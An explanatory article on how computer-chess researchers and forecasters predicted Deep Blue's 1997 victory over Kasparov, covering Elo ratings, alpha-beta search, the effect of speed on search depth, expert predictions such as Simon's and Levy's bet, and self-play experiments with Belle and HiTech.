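# Predicting when a computer would beat the world chess champion from hardware speed and rating trends

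## How computer speed can be turned into a chess rating and a date

From the late 1970s, computer-chess researchers measured how much stronger a chess program became when it ran on a faster machine or looked further ahead. They and technology writers such as Ray Kurzweil used such trends to estimate when a computer would beat the world champion. Several of their estimates were close to the actual date, 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov.

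Chess suited such forecasts because tournament players have numerical ratings, so a forecaster could place the champion and a machine on the same scale. Chess programs also choose moves mostly by calculation, and simple arithmetic describes how the amount they can calculate depends on hardware speed.

### The rating scale

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, designed the rating system for the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The World Chess Federation, known as FIDE, adopted it at the start of the 1970s. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the gap between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

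expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players should each average 0.5 points per game. A player with a 200-point lead should average 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 1/1.316 ≈ 0.76, or about 76 points in 100 games. The formula does not determine how many of those points come from draws.

The 400 in the formula was chosen partly for convenience, according to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). The USCF already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and a player one class above an opponent was supposed to score 75%, or odds of three to one. Using 400 gives a player with a 200-point lead odds of 3.16 to one, which is close, and keeps the numbers round.

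The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. If one version of a program scores 64% against another, it is about 100 points stronger. Program designers played a program against a copy of itself that had less time or search depth, and calculated the rating gain from the score. But according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, so they show how far apart two programs are but not how either would rank among people.

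To get a rating on the human scale, a machine has to play rated humans, and few such games were ever played. Regan counts at most a few hundred in forty years of notable human-computer matches under tournament conditions, with about a dozen for any major version of a machine. Twelve games give only a rough rating, because a machine that scores seven out of twelve instead of six is rated 58 points higher.

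On the FIDE scale, players loosely call anyone above 2200 a master, and the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785, Garry Kasparov's was 2851 and Magnus Carlsen's was 2882.

USCF and FIDE ratings are separate scales, because each federation computes its ratings from its own pool of games. The current conversion, which Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give for players above 2000, is

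USCF rating = 20 + 1.02 × FIDE rating

A FIDE rating of 2800 thus corresponds to 2876 on the American (USCF) scale. The difference matters because many old claims about machines used American ratings. In 1988, Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, won a prize for a rating above 2650 over 25 games. Hsu (1999), who designed the chess chips for both machines, specifies that this rating was on the USCF scale. Today's conversion would turn 2650 into roughly 2580 FIDE, but this is only a guide, since the two scales have drifted relative to each other and the gap may have been different in 1988.

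### How a program searches

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the basic design of a chess program. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side produces around 1,000 continuations. Shannon estimated that a forty-move game has 10^120 continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

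A program therefore has to stop early and estimate. It looks ahead a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one player. At the end of each line of play, it scores the position with a formula called an evaluation function. Shannon's example counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It then took off half a point for each weak pawn of certain kinds, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

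The program chooses a move by working back from these scores using a rule called minimax. At each of its own turns it takes the highest score, and at each of the opponent's turns it assumes the lowest. Shannon illustrated the rule with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Some other line might have led to a much better score for White, but it doesn't affect the choice because Black would not have allowed it.

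Full-width search, often called brute force, examines every legal move to a given depth. Selective search examines only a few promising moves, which is closer to what people do. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) recounts that selective programs kept discarding important moves, especially sacrifices. By the early 1980s, full-width programs had mostly overtaken them. This shift helped the forecasters because the amount of computation a full-width search needs is easy to calculate.

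Searching every line of play would be impractical. Marsland puts the average number of legal moves at about 35, so a full search of eight plies would end in 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning removes most of them without changing the move the program selects.

Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and turns to a second candidate. The first opponent reply it tries wins the queen for nothing. This refutation shows that the second candidate is worse than the first, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies. To be sure of the refutation, however, it must check all of its own answers to the loss of the queen. The search therefore alternates between plies where one move is enough and plies where it must examine every move, so only about half the plies multiply the work in full.

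Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. With W moves in every position and an even depth D, the smallest possible search ends in

2 × W^(D/2) − 1

positions. For 35 moves and eight plies that is about three million, against 2.25 trillion. The saving depends on trying good moves first. If the program always tried the worst move first, Hsu notes, alpha-beta would save nothing; with good ordering, it lets a program search roughly twice as deep in the same time.

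Other software improvements could also add as much strength as faster hardware. A score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces is misleading, so programs use quiescence search, which follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplied the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies would have multiplied it by up to a thousand.

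### Why depth grows with the logarithm of speed

After pruning, each extra ply still multiplies the work by some number, the effective branching factor. In the best case for alpha-beta this is close to the square root of the number of legal moves, and the square root of 35 is 5.9. Regan likewise gives about 6 for typical positions. (Later programs brought it below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at some risk of missing something.)

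With a factor of 6, a machine that searches eight plies in three minutes needs 18 minutes for nine plies and 108 minutes for ten. Tournament rules do not allow that, so the extra depth has to come from speed, which chess programmers usually measure in positions per second. If N is the number of positions a machine can examine in the time for one move and b is the effective branching factor, then N is roughly b^D, and

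D = log N / log b

Search depth grows with the logarithm of speed. Multiplying the speed by six adds one ply, and multiplying it by a thousand adds just under four. Doubling it adds log 2 / log 6, or 0.39 of a ply, which in practice means that the machine completes the next ply on more of its moves.

If each extra ply adds the same number of rating points, each doubling of speed does too. Suppose a ply adds 200 points, about what the programmer Ken Thompson measured at shallow depths. A doubling then adds 0.39 × 200, or about 77 points. Experiments have to test whether the tenth ply helps as much as the sixth. If it doesn't, rating will not rise in a straight line with each doubling of speed.

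### The crossing date

The forecasting argument now takes three steps. Machine speed doubles every T years. Each doubling adds k rating points. The champion's rating, R_c, hardly moves. If the best machine has rating R0 in year t0, it gains k points every T years, and it draws level with the champion in the year

t0 + (R_c − R0) × T / k

In a hypothetical example, the best machine is rated 2250 in 1984 and the champion 2800. Computer speed doubles every two years, and each doubling adds 100 points to the machine's rating. Closing the 550-point gap takes 5.5 doublings, or 11 years, so the machine would catch the champion in 1995.

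| Year | Speed (1984 = 1) | Machine's rating | Expected score per game against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 | 2250 | 4% |
| 1986 | 2 | 2350 | 7% |
| 1988 | 4 | 2450 | 12% |
| 1990 | 8 | 2550 | 19% |
| 1992 | 16 | 2650 | 30% |
| 1994 | 32 | 2750 | 43% |
| 1995 | 45 | 2800 | 50% |

As the last column shows, the machine should score half the points at the crossing, so either side would be equally likely to win a match. To score 76%, the machine would need another 200 rating points, which it reaches in 1999 in this example. With luck, it could also win a short match a year or two before the crossing. So even if every number in the formula is right, the formula doesn't fix the year in which a computer will first beat the champion.

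The assumption about the champion is the safest of the three steps. Fischer held the title in the early 1970s and Carlsen reached his highest rating in 2014, yet their peak ratings are less than 100 points apart. At the invented rate, a machine would gain that many points in two years.

Regular doubling is less secure, because a team with money can add processors instead of waiting for faster ones. Hsu observed that adding processors could produce a machine more than a hundred times faster than the 1997 Deep Blue without faster chess chips. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years of progress at one doubling every two years. Chess programs do not benefit fully from extra processors, so the real gain would be smaller, but a single well-funded project could still move the date by years.

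### Speed trend and calendar trend

The argument so far is a speed trend: it extrapolates rating against computer speed or search depth, and needs a separate forecast of speed before it yields a year. A forecaster can skip all of this and plot the rating of the best machine against the year. This calendar trend needs only the number of points gained per year, g, and its crossing date is

t0 + (R_c − R0) / g

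In the invented example, 100 points every two years is 50 points a year, and both methods give 1995. They agree because the example assumes that all the improvement comes from faster hardware. If programmers also added 20 points a year through better evaluation and pruning, the best machine would gain 70 points a year, and the calendar trend would put the crossing late in 1991. The speed trend would still give 1995, since an experiment that runs one program at several speeds holds the software fixed.

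A calendar trend thus includes every source of progress, even those nobody has identified, and it uses ratings from actual play. But it gives no reason to expect the rate to continue. The speed trend provides a reason, and a researcher can test it in the laboratory with hundreds of games. It also gives the speed needed to match the champion regardless of the date, which in the example is 45 times the speed of the 1984 machine. A forecaster who knew only that machines had been gaining 70 points a year could not have said how much of the gain came from hardware, or what would happen if a company suddenly paid for a machine a hundred times faster.

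## Forecasts by expert judgement, 1957 to 1988

Nobody measured how a program's rating rose with its speed until the late 1970s, so earlier forecasts of when a computer would become champion relied on judgement. Many experts still relied on it in the 1980s. Some forecasters expected a champion machine thirty years too early, while others ruled out achievements that were only months away.

### Simon and Newell's prediction

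On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), presents the content as joint work with Allen Newell, another of the field's founders. It made four predictions. The first was that a computer would hold the world chess title by 1967, unless the rules kept it from competing. The others were that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

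Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passages in which Simon gave his reasons for these predictions. The main one was a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to prove mathematical theorems. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer, and its designers also used it to predict how people would tackle the same problems. Simon mentioned other programs that designed small electric motors, composed music and learned to tell letters apart. He described one as playing "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several as knowing "the rudiments of chess". He warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. He also cited the speed of progress in the field, but gave no figure for it.

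There was little evidence from chess itself. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) date the first programs that could follow the rules to 1958. In 1966 MacHack-6, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first to play as well as an average tournament player, whose rating they put at about 1500. The ten years were nearly over, and the best machine was still more than 1,000 points below the world's best players. With a gap of 1,000 points, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 300 games.

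Some chess players had expected the prediction to fail. One, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled reading about Simon and Newell's chess program and laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that the match was not for an official world title. In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open for some sixty years. This was the closest example he found of a computer proving an important new theorem, so that prediction also took about four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed.

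In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position. He was right that a machine could beat the world champion, at a time when many strong players thought otherwise, but the date he predicted was thirty years too early.

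### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, attended a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy of Stanford University, a leading figure in artificial intelligence, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

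Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled thinking of McCarthy: "He just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess." A few weeks earlier, Levy had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s.

Two more people bet against Levy. Seymour Papert of MIT, whom Levy met at a later workshop, was so confident that he offered to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy said this would be unfair to Papert, and they bet £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped write a chess program called COKO, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped develop.

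No program came close to beating Levy for most of the bet's ten years. Until 1977 there seemed "no point in my playing a formal challenge match", he wrote in a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Then Chess 4.5, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, started winning tournaments against people. It ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers in the world. *Chess match* (1977), Carnegie-Mellon University's press release for a match between the program and Levy that April, gave ratings of 2070 for the program and 2375 for Levy. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who worked on computer chess at the university, put the program's chances at about one in ten. Levy won the first game, so they did not need to play the second.

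The deciding match, against a newer version of the program, Chess 4.7, began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, days before the bet expired. Levy (1978) described the games a few weeks later. In the first he underestimated a sacrifice, and the program reached an ending three pawns ahead but could not win it. He won the next two by "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully", waiting for the program to damage its own position. He then needed only half a point to keep his money, but in the fourth game he attacked to see whether he could out-calculate the program, and lost. He went back to waiting in the fifth and won.

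The final score was 3.5–1.5. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, gives 4.5–1.5, which would take six games. *Levy versus Chess 1978*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, records the moves of five, and Levy confirmed in his oral history that they never played the sixth.

The match was closer than the ratings implied. Levy put his own rating at about 2365 on the international scale, or roughly 2510 on the American one. If Chess 4.7 was still rated 2070, its expected score under the formula was 7% per game, or less than half a point from five games. It scored one and a half points and had a winning position in another game. Five games are a small sample, and Levy lost one of them while trying an experiment, but he wrote that the match had been "far more difficult for me than I had dreamed possible" when he made the bet.

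McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid Levy promptly. Kozdrowicki never paid, according to a letter by Levy reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki page *David Levy*. In 1979 Levy bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no computer would beat him for another five years. He won that bet too, beating the computer world champion, Cray Blitz, in 1984.

### Forecasts that were too late

Unlike Levy's opponents, most leading chess players underestimated computers. In Communications of the ACM, Monty Newborn, who organised the first computer-chess tournaments, later described grandmasters in 1970 as "generally in denial". Some argued that good players used intuition, which nobody could program. Edward Lasker, a 92-year-old master who attended the 1977 computer world championship, took a similar view. "Some thoughts you can't program," he told a reporter for Sports Illustrated's *Let's go,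 big beige machine!* (1977). Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was writing a chess program himself, disagreed, saying that a computer does not get tired, remembers a great deal and is very fast.

Levy made the same mistake. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange website PaperBackSwap, he wrote that he would win his bet and would still win if it ran for another ten years. Both predictions were correct. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the title below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters.

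Experts in computing were also divided. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. The year before, Ken Thompson's Belle, at Bell Laboratories, had become the first program to reach master level, with an American rating of 2203.

The most famous of these misjudgements came from Kasparov, the world champion. Asked at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 whether a machine would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who found computers difficult to play. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California. According to Regan, HiTech, built by Berliner's group, also won a match against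 the grandmaster Arnold Denker in 1988.

### Why these judgements missed

Simon, Newell and McCarthy all named a period of ten years, but none of them had a rate of improvement to base it on. For McCarthy to win the bet, a program had to rise from around 1500 to Levy's level of about 2500 on the American scale, a gain of 100 points a year. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) later put the best programs at just above 1600 in 1974 and Belle at 2203 in September 1983, a gain of only about 66 points a year.

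The same figures could have helped the ACM panel. Levy gave Bobby Fischer's rating at retirement as 2780, which was 577 points above Belle. At 66 points a year, a machine would have closed that gap by the middle of 1992. Extrapolating from two points is crude, and the result is five years early, but it is much closer than "never". Levy did not make this calculation in his article. He wrote that a challenge to human world champions was "only a matter of time" and predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years, which happened after four.

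However, extrapolating from ratings would not always have produced a better forecast than expert judgement. Newborn put a leading program's 1970 rating at around 1600, and by Levy's figures the best programs were only slightly stronger four years later. Someone extrapolating from those years would have predicted almost no progress, and might have agreed with Levy that an electronic champion was science fiction.

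The optimists were also wrong about how progress would come. Simon and Newell studied how people solve problems and expected a chess program to succeed in a similar way, using rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves. Hsu and colleagues call the supporters of this approach the "emulation camp" and say that they dominated the early years, when computer chess was more theory than practice. In the 1970s they lost ground to an "engineering camp", whose programs searched every move on the fastest computers available. When McCarthy sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet and was sorry that progress had come from brute force.

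Simon never accepted that speed was the main explanation. In their section of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge with most of Deep Blue's improvement over the previous year, noting that its speed had only doubled, which added a fraction of a ply. This is a good argument about one year, but it does not support the 1957 forecast. Cray Blitz, the champion program of 1986, examined about 100,000 positions per second, and Deep Blue examined 200 million. Speed had therefore doubled eleven times in eleven years, and Simon and Newell's case had not depended on any such growth.

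Many of the doubters, like the optimists, assumed that a champion program would have to think like a person. They watched programs make moves no master would consider and concluded that the necessary ideas were missing. Levy attributed his pessimism in 1973 to a "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades". He was right about the lack of new concepts, but programs could improve a great deal without them.

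Some of the faults that masters saw in chess programs came from shallow search. Berliner judged the tactics of Chess 4.5 to be of grandmaster quality but its long-term planning to be only mediocre. Levy's waiting strategy exploited this weakness. He first checked that the program had no trick available within the next few moves, then made a move whose purpose would become clear only beyond the program's search depth. How far ahead he had to plan therefore depended on the machine. A program that searches eight plies will miss a plan that wins a pawn after twelve, but searching four plies deeper would let it find the plan without any better understanding of strategy. When Levy faced Deep Thought in 1989, he reached a very good position in the first game but lost all four. He told the Computer History Museum, "The program could just see too much."

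Another problem with Kasparov's answer was that the question was whether a computer could defeat any grandmaster, not Kasparov in particular, and weaker players occasionally beat grandmasters. In 1983 Belle was rated about 300 points below a 2500-rated grandmaster, so the formula gave it roughly 15 points in 100 games against one. Some of those points would have come from draws, but even if machines had stopped improving, Kasparov would have been right only if no grandmaster lost to any machine for twelve more years.

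### What Levy knew

McCarthy knew far more about artificial intelligence, but Levy had the advantage of having recently beaten a chess program, so he knew how large the gap was between it and a player of his own strength. He also kept checking that gap as director of the ACM's annual computer-chess tournaments from 1971, where he watched the strongest programs and talked to the people who wrote them. Creative Computing (1977) describes an evening when he played many of the programs at once and seemed worried about only one game, against the Northwestern program.

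The bet also required an easier prediction than the one Simon and Newell had attempted. The computer had to beat Levy himself, who knew his own strength better than anyone and could study the machine and prepare for it. He could not predict when computers would reach a given level, but he only needed to know that they were far below his own and that ten years was not long.

This knowledge was much less useful over longer periods, as Levy's 1973 remarks show. But he changed his mind as the evidence changed, and in November 1978, two months after winning, he wrote that "within a decade or two" the world chess champion might well be a computer program. Deep Blue beat the champion between 18 and 19 years later.

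## Experiments on how much strength extra speed buys, 1977 to 1990

Chess 4.7, which won a game against Levy in 1978, was a full-width program, and researchers could measure how much such programs gained from extra speed.

### The turn to full-width search

Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, two engineering students at Northwestern University, started the program Chess in 1968, and David Slate joined them the next year. Up to version 3.6 it was a selective program, which scored the available moves with a simple formula and searched only those that scored best. It won the first three American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. Yet in a passage reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin described its play as "low class C chess", which means a rating not far above 1400, and said they expected its luck to end in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders".

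In 1973 they rewrote the program. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, also at Northwestern, they replaced selective search with full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new version, Chess 4.0, won that year's championship within months, with little testing. By 1979 versions of Chess had won eight of the first ten American championships and the 1977 world computer title.

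The change also made the effect of a faster computer easier to predict. If a selective program discards the best move at the start, extra speed will not help it find that move. Its designers must also decide whether to use extra speed to consider more candidate moves or to search deeper. A full-width program uses the extra speed to search deeper. Chess 4.5 used iterative deepening, in which it completed a search of one ply, then two, then three, until its time ran out. The depth it reached depended on the speed of the computer and the time on the clock.

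Other programmers made the same switch. Cray Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. A faster Cray computer let its programmers stop discarding moves and still keep much of the program's chess knowledge, and Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983. The 1980 title was decided by a playoff in which Belle, the full-width machine from Bell Laboratories, easily beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs still competing. Marsland, in a book with a preface by Thompson (1990), called Belle's win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the experiments described below tested it with hundreds of games.

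### Newborn's rule

According to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000), in 1978 Monty Newborn and James Gillogly independently published the first attempts to relate a program's strength to computing power. Gillogly plotted playing strength against the logarithm of machine power and called the result a technology curve. Newborn counted the positions that various programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared these counts with the programs' tournament ratings.

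Newborn suggested that doubling the speed of a full-width program adds about 100 rating points. If a program has rating R0 when it searches N0 positions per move, its rating at N positions is then

R = R0 + 100 × log2(N / N0)

A machine ten times as fast should gain 332 points, and one a thousand times as fast should gain almost exactly 1,000.

Newborn's method had the advantage of using results from real tournaments, but the programs it compared differed in more than speed. Chess 4.5 had a rating of 2070 in 1977 on a Control Data Cyber 176, the computer on which Chess 4.7 later examined about 3,600 positions per second. By 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle examined 160,000 per second, about 44 times as many. That is about five and a half doublings, so the rule would put Belle about 550 points above Chess 4.5, but Belle's rating in 1983 was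 2203, only 133 points higher.

This comparison does not refute the rule, because the two programs evaluated positions differently and neither rating was very precise. But it shows how much a curve fitted to different programs depends on which ones are included. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers had to keep the program the same and change only how far it searched.

### Thompson's experiments with Belle

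Ken Thompson played versions of Belle, which he and Joe Condon had built in 1977, against each other. In his first experiment, a version that searched P plies played 20 games against an otherwise identical version that searched P + 1, starting with three plies against four and working upwards. Newborn writes in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that P ran from 3 to 8, which would make six matches. Heinz counts 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, which makes five matches, the last between seven and eight plies.

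The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which in turn scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. To convert such scores into rating gaps, the Elo formula can be turned round. If the stronger side scores a fraction s of the points, the gap is

d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

A score of 16 out of 20 corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log10(4), or 241 points. Heinz gives the average gain over the whole experiment as 246 points per ply, so the average gain in the three deepest matches must have been about 274 points.

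| Match | Deeper version's score out of 20 | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 plies against 3 | 16 | 241 |
| 5 plies against 4 | 14.5 | 168 |
| Average of 6 against 5, 7 against 6 and 8 against 7 | about 16.5 | about 274 |

There is no sign here that extra depth was becoming less useful.

The average also fitted Newborn's rule closely. Condon and Thompson assumed an effective branching factor of 5.5, so searching one more ply takes 5.5 times as much work. Since log2(5.5) = 2.46, each extra ply requires about two and a half doublings of speed. At 100 points per doubling, each ply should add 246 points, which they rounded to 250.

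Belle's history supports this conversion between speed and depth. Belle examined about 5,000 positions per second when it beat Chess 4.7 in the American championship in December 1978. The increase to 160,000 was 32-fold, or five doublings, and should have added log 32 / log 5.5 = 2.03 plies. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that Belle searched eight full plies "easily" and that "the other one", apparently an earlier machine, probably searched six.

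Condon and Thompson published a second, larger experiment in 1983. Six versions of Belle, searching from four to nine plies, all played each other in 20-game matches, for a total of 300 games. Each version's rating was therefore based on 100 games against five opponents rather than on a single match.

This time the average gain was 217 points per ply, or about 1,085 points between four plies and nine. From four to six plies the results agreed with the predicted 250 points per ply. Beyond that, Condon and Thompson wrote, "ratings do not grow as fast as predicted". If the two steps up to six plies gained at least 250 points each, the three steps from six to nine averaged at most about 195. Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader.

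### The dispute over flattening

In Thompson's second experiment, gains began to shrink above a rating of 2000, while Newborn's curve stayed almost straight until about 2500. Newborn accepted that the curve must flatten eventually, because no program can do better than perfect play. But nobody knew how soon it would flatten, and a forecast for a champion rated near 2800 depended on that.

A small decline in the gain from each doubling of speed can greatly lower a long-range forecast. In a newsgroup discussion that Uski started in 1996, John Stanback imagined a program rated 2200 at 1,000 positions per second. Its first doubling of speed added 70 points, and each later doubling added 10% less than the one before. After 16 doublings, at about 64 million positions per second, the program would be rated 2763, compared with 3320 if every doubling added 70 points. The two assumptions give almost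 the same ratings over the first few doublings, which were all that anyone could measure.

Thompson's matches were too short to decide between them. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that fraction is, in the simple form Heinz uses,

s(w) = √( w(1 − w) / n )

For a score of 15 out of 20 this is about 0.097, and the 95% range runs from 56% to 94%. In rating points, the gap could be anything from about 40 to about 480. (The formula ignores draws, which make results less variable, so the true range is somewhat narrower.)

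If the value of an extra ply fell from 250 rating points at shallow depths to 150 at greater ones, the deeper version's expected score would drop from 81% to 70%, or by about two points in a 20-game match. The standard error of the difference between two such matches is larger, at about 2.7 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a serious decline or show one that did not exist. Heinz estimated that settling the question would take at least 1,000 games per match, fifty times as many as in Thompson's matches.

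The round robin was more informative than any single match, but Heinz still found only a slight hint that strength was levelling off from six plies onwards, and he judged the results not statistically significant. Longer matches at greater depths would have taken Thompson much more computer time, because each extra ply multiplied the time per move by about five and a half.

In 1985 Newborn tried a method that needed less computing. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies, and recorded how often each new ply changed its choice of move. A deeper search can improve a program's play only if it changes the move. Heinz reports that the results closely matched Thompson's self-play results and reached two plies deeper. However, the method assumes that a move found by a deeper search is better than the one it replaces, and it does not measure how much better.

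Another self-play experiment, published in 1988 by two researchers named Szabo, came close to having enough games. Their program TechMate played 6,882 games against itself on a pair of Atari home computers. They varied the thinking time instead of the depth, and found an average gain of 156 rating points per doubling, with slightly smaller gains at longer times. But the number of games per match ranged from 1,367 down to 32, and the versions with the longest thinking times, where a drop in gains should have been clearest, played too few.

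Newborn and Thompson may also both have been right, because they were measuring different things. Newborn's curve compared different programs, and the faster ones were often newer and had better software. Better software could have kept his curve straight even if extra speed was helping less and less. Thompson kept the software fixed, so his results reflected only the effect of speed.

Thompson believed that the gains would shrink. In his oral history he called the curve "asymptotic", but said that Belle had still been on the steep part, where nobody could tell where it would level off. The evidence from the 1980s clearly showed that an extra ply made a program much stronger, at least up to nine plies. The evidence that the gains shrank was weaker, because the shrinking in Thompson's second experiment may have been chance. The first self-play experiment to show shrinking gains with statistical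 confidence came in 2000, when Heinz tested a different program, Fritz 6, with more than 1,000 games per match.

### HiTech and LoTech

These experiments did not show whether every program gained the same strength from an extra ply. Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch and Murray Campbell investigated this at Carnegie Mellon University with HiTech, the machine that had beaten Arnold Denker. They made a second program, LoTech, by removing much of HiTech's chess knowledge. LoTech still counted material and evaluated pawn structure and how central its pieces were, but it did not consider king safety or other special features of a position.

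They then made six versions of each program, one for each search depth from four to nine plies. Each of the twelve versions played every other in a 16-game match, for a total of 1,056 games. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, posted the scores in a newsgroup discussion, Arsenault's *Suggested chess experiment* (1999). A few of the numbers in his post are wrong, but they can be corrected from the totals. The table gives the winner's points out of 16 for three kinds of match.

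| Depth in plies | HiTech against HiTech one ply shallower | LoTech against LoTech one ply shallower | HiTech against LoTech at the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | 12 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 8 | 13 | 14 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 14 | 13.5 |

Both depth and knowledge clearly helped. At every depth HiTech scored at least three quarters of the points against LoTech, so Berliner's group had good reason to keep the knowledge in. But LoTech could make up for its ignorance by searching further. With five plies it drew its match against four-ply HiTech 8–8, and with nine plies it narrowly beat seven-ply HiTech, 8.5–7.5. (Hyatt wrote that nine-ply LoTech was level with six-ply HiTech, but the scores show it winning that match 9.5–6.5.)

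HiTech's extra knowledge was therefore worth about one ply at shallow depths and two at greater ones. With a branching factor of 5.5, LoTech would need to be 5 to 30 times as fast to play equally well. Such knowledge was worth adding to a program only if it slowed the program down by less than this.

The experiment's results were less clear on which program gained more from depth. Heinz gives average gains of 195 points per ply for HiTech and 232 for LoTech, which suggests that a program with less knowledge gains more from searching deeper, perhaps because the search makes up for some of the missing knowledge. In the 1996 discussion, Andreas Junghanns drew the same conclusion from similar experiments he had run at the University of Alberta, but Hyatt remembered Berliner's paper as showing the opposite.

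The scores give some support to each of them. LoTech did better than HiTech against versions of itself that searched one ply less. But if LoTech had been gaining faster, HiTech's lead at equal depth should have shrunk as both searched further. Instead it grew from 12 points to 13.5, an increase small enough to be chance. Junghanns said he would draw no conclusions from the HiTech and LoTech data, because the matches were only 16 games long, one crucial result was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly.

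Hyatt argued more broadly that any change to a program changes its curve of rating against speed, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. The figure of 100 rating points per doubling of speed came from Newborn's set of programs and from Belle. Forecasters could not assume it would hold for a machine with a different evaluation function, such as the one that would eventually play the world champion.

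### Self-play and play against people

By 1990 researchers had published several measurements of how much extra speed raised a program's rating. When converted at 2.46 doublings per ply, all except TechMate's are fairly close to Newborn's 100 points per doubling.

| Program | Published | Games per match | Gain per ply | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 20 | 246 | 100 |
| Belle | 1983 | 20 | 217 | 88 |
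| TechMate | 1988 | 32 to 1,367 | – | 156 |
| HiTech | 1990 | 16 | 195 | 79 |
| LoTech | 1990 | 16 | 232 | 94 |

However, all of these results came from games between computers, mostly between versions of the same program. A forecaster could apply them to a match with the world champion only if an extra ply helped as much against a person as against another version of the program.

An extra ply was probably worth less against people than against a shallower version of the same program. Two versions with the same evaluation function favor the same kinds of position and make the same errors in scoring them. The deeper version searches nearly everything the shallower one does, plus one more ply, so that ply is the only difference between them and can decide game after game. A person has different strengths and weaknesses, many of them unrelated to that ply. Levy's waiting strategy in 1978 relied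 on plans that went well beyond the program's search depth, and one more ply would not have uncovered most of them.

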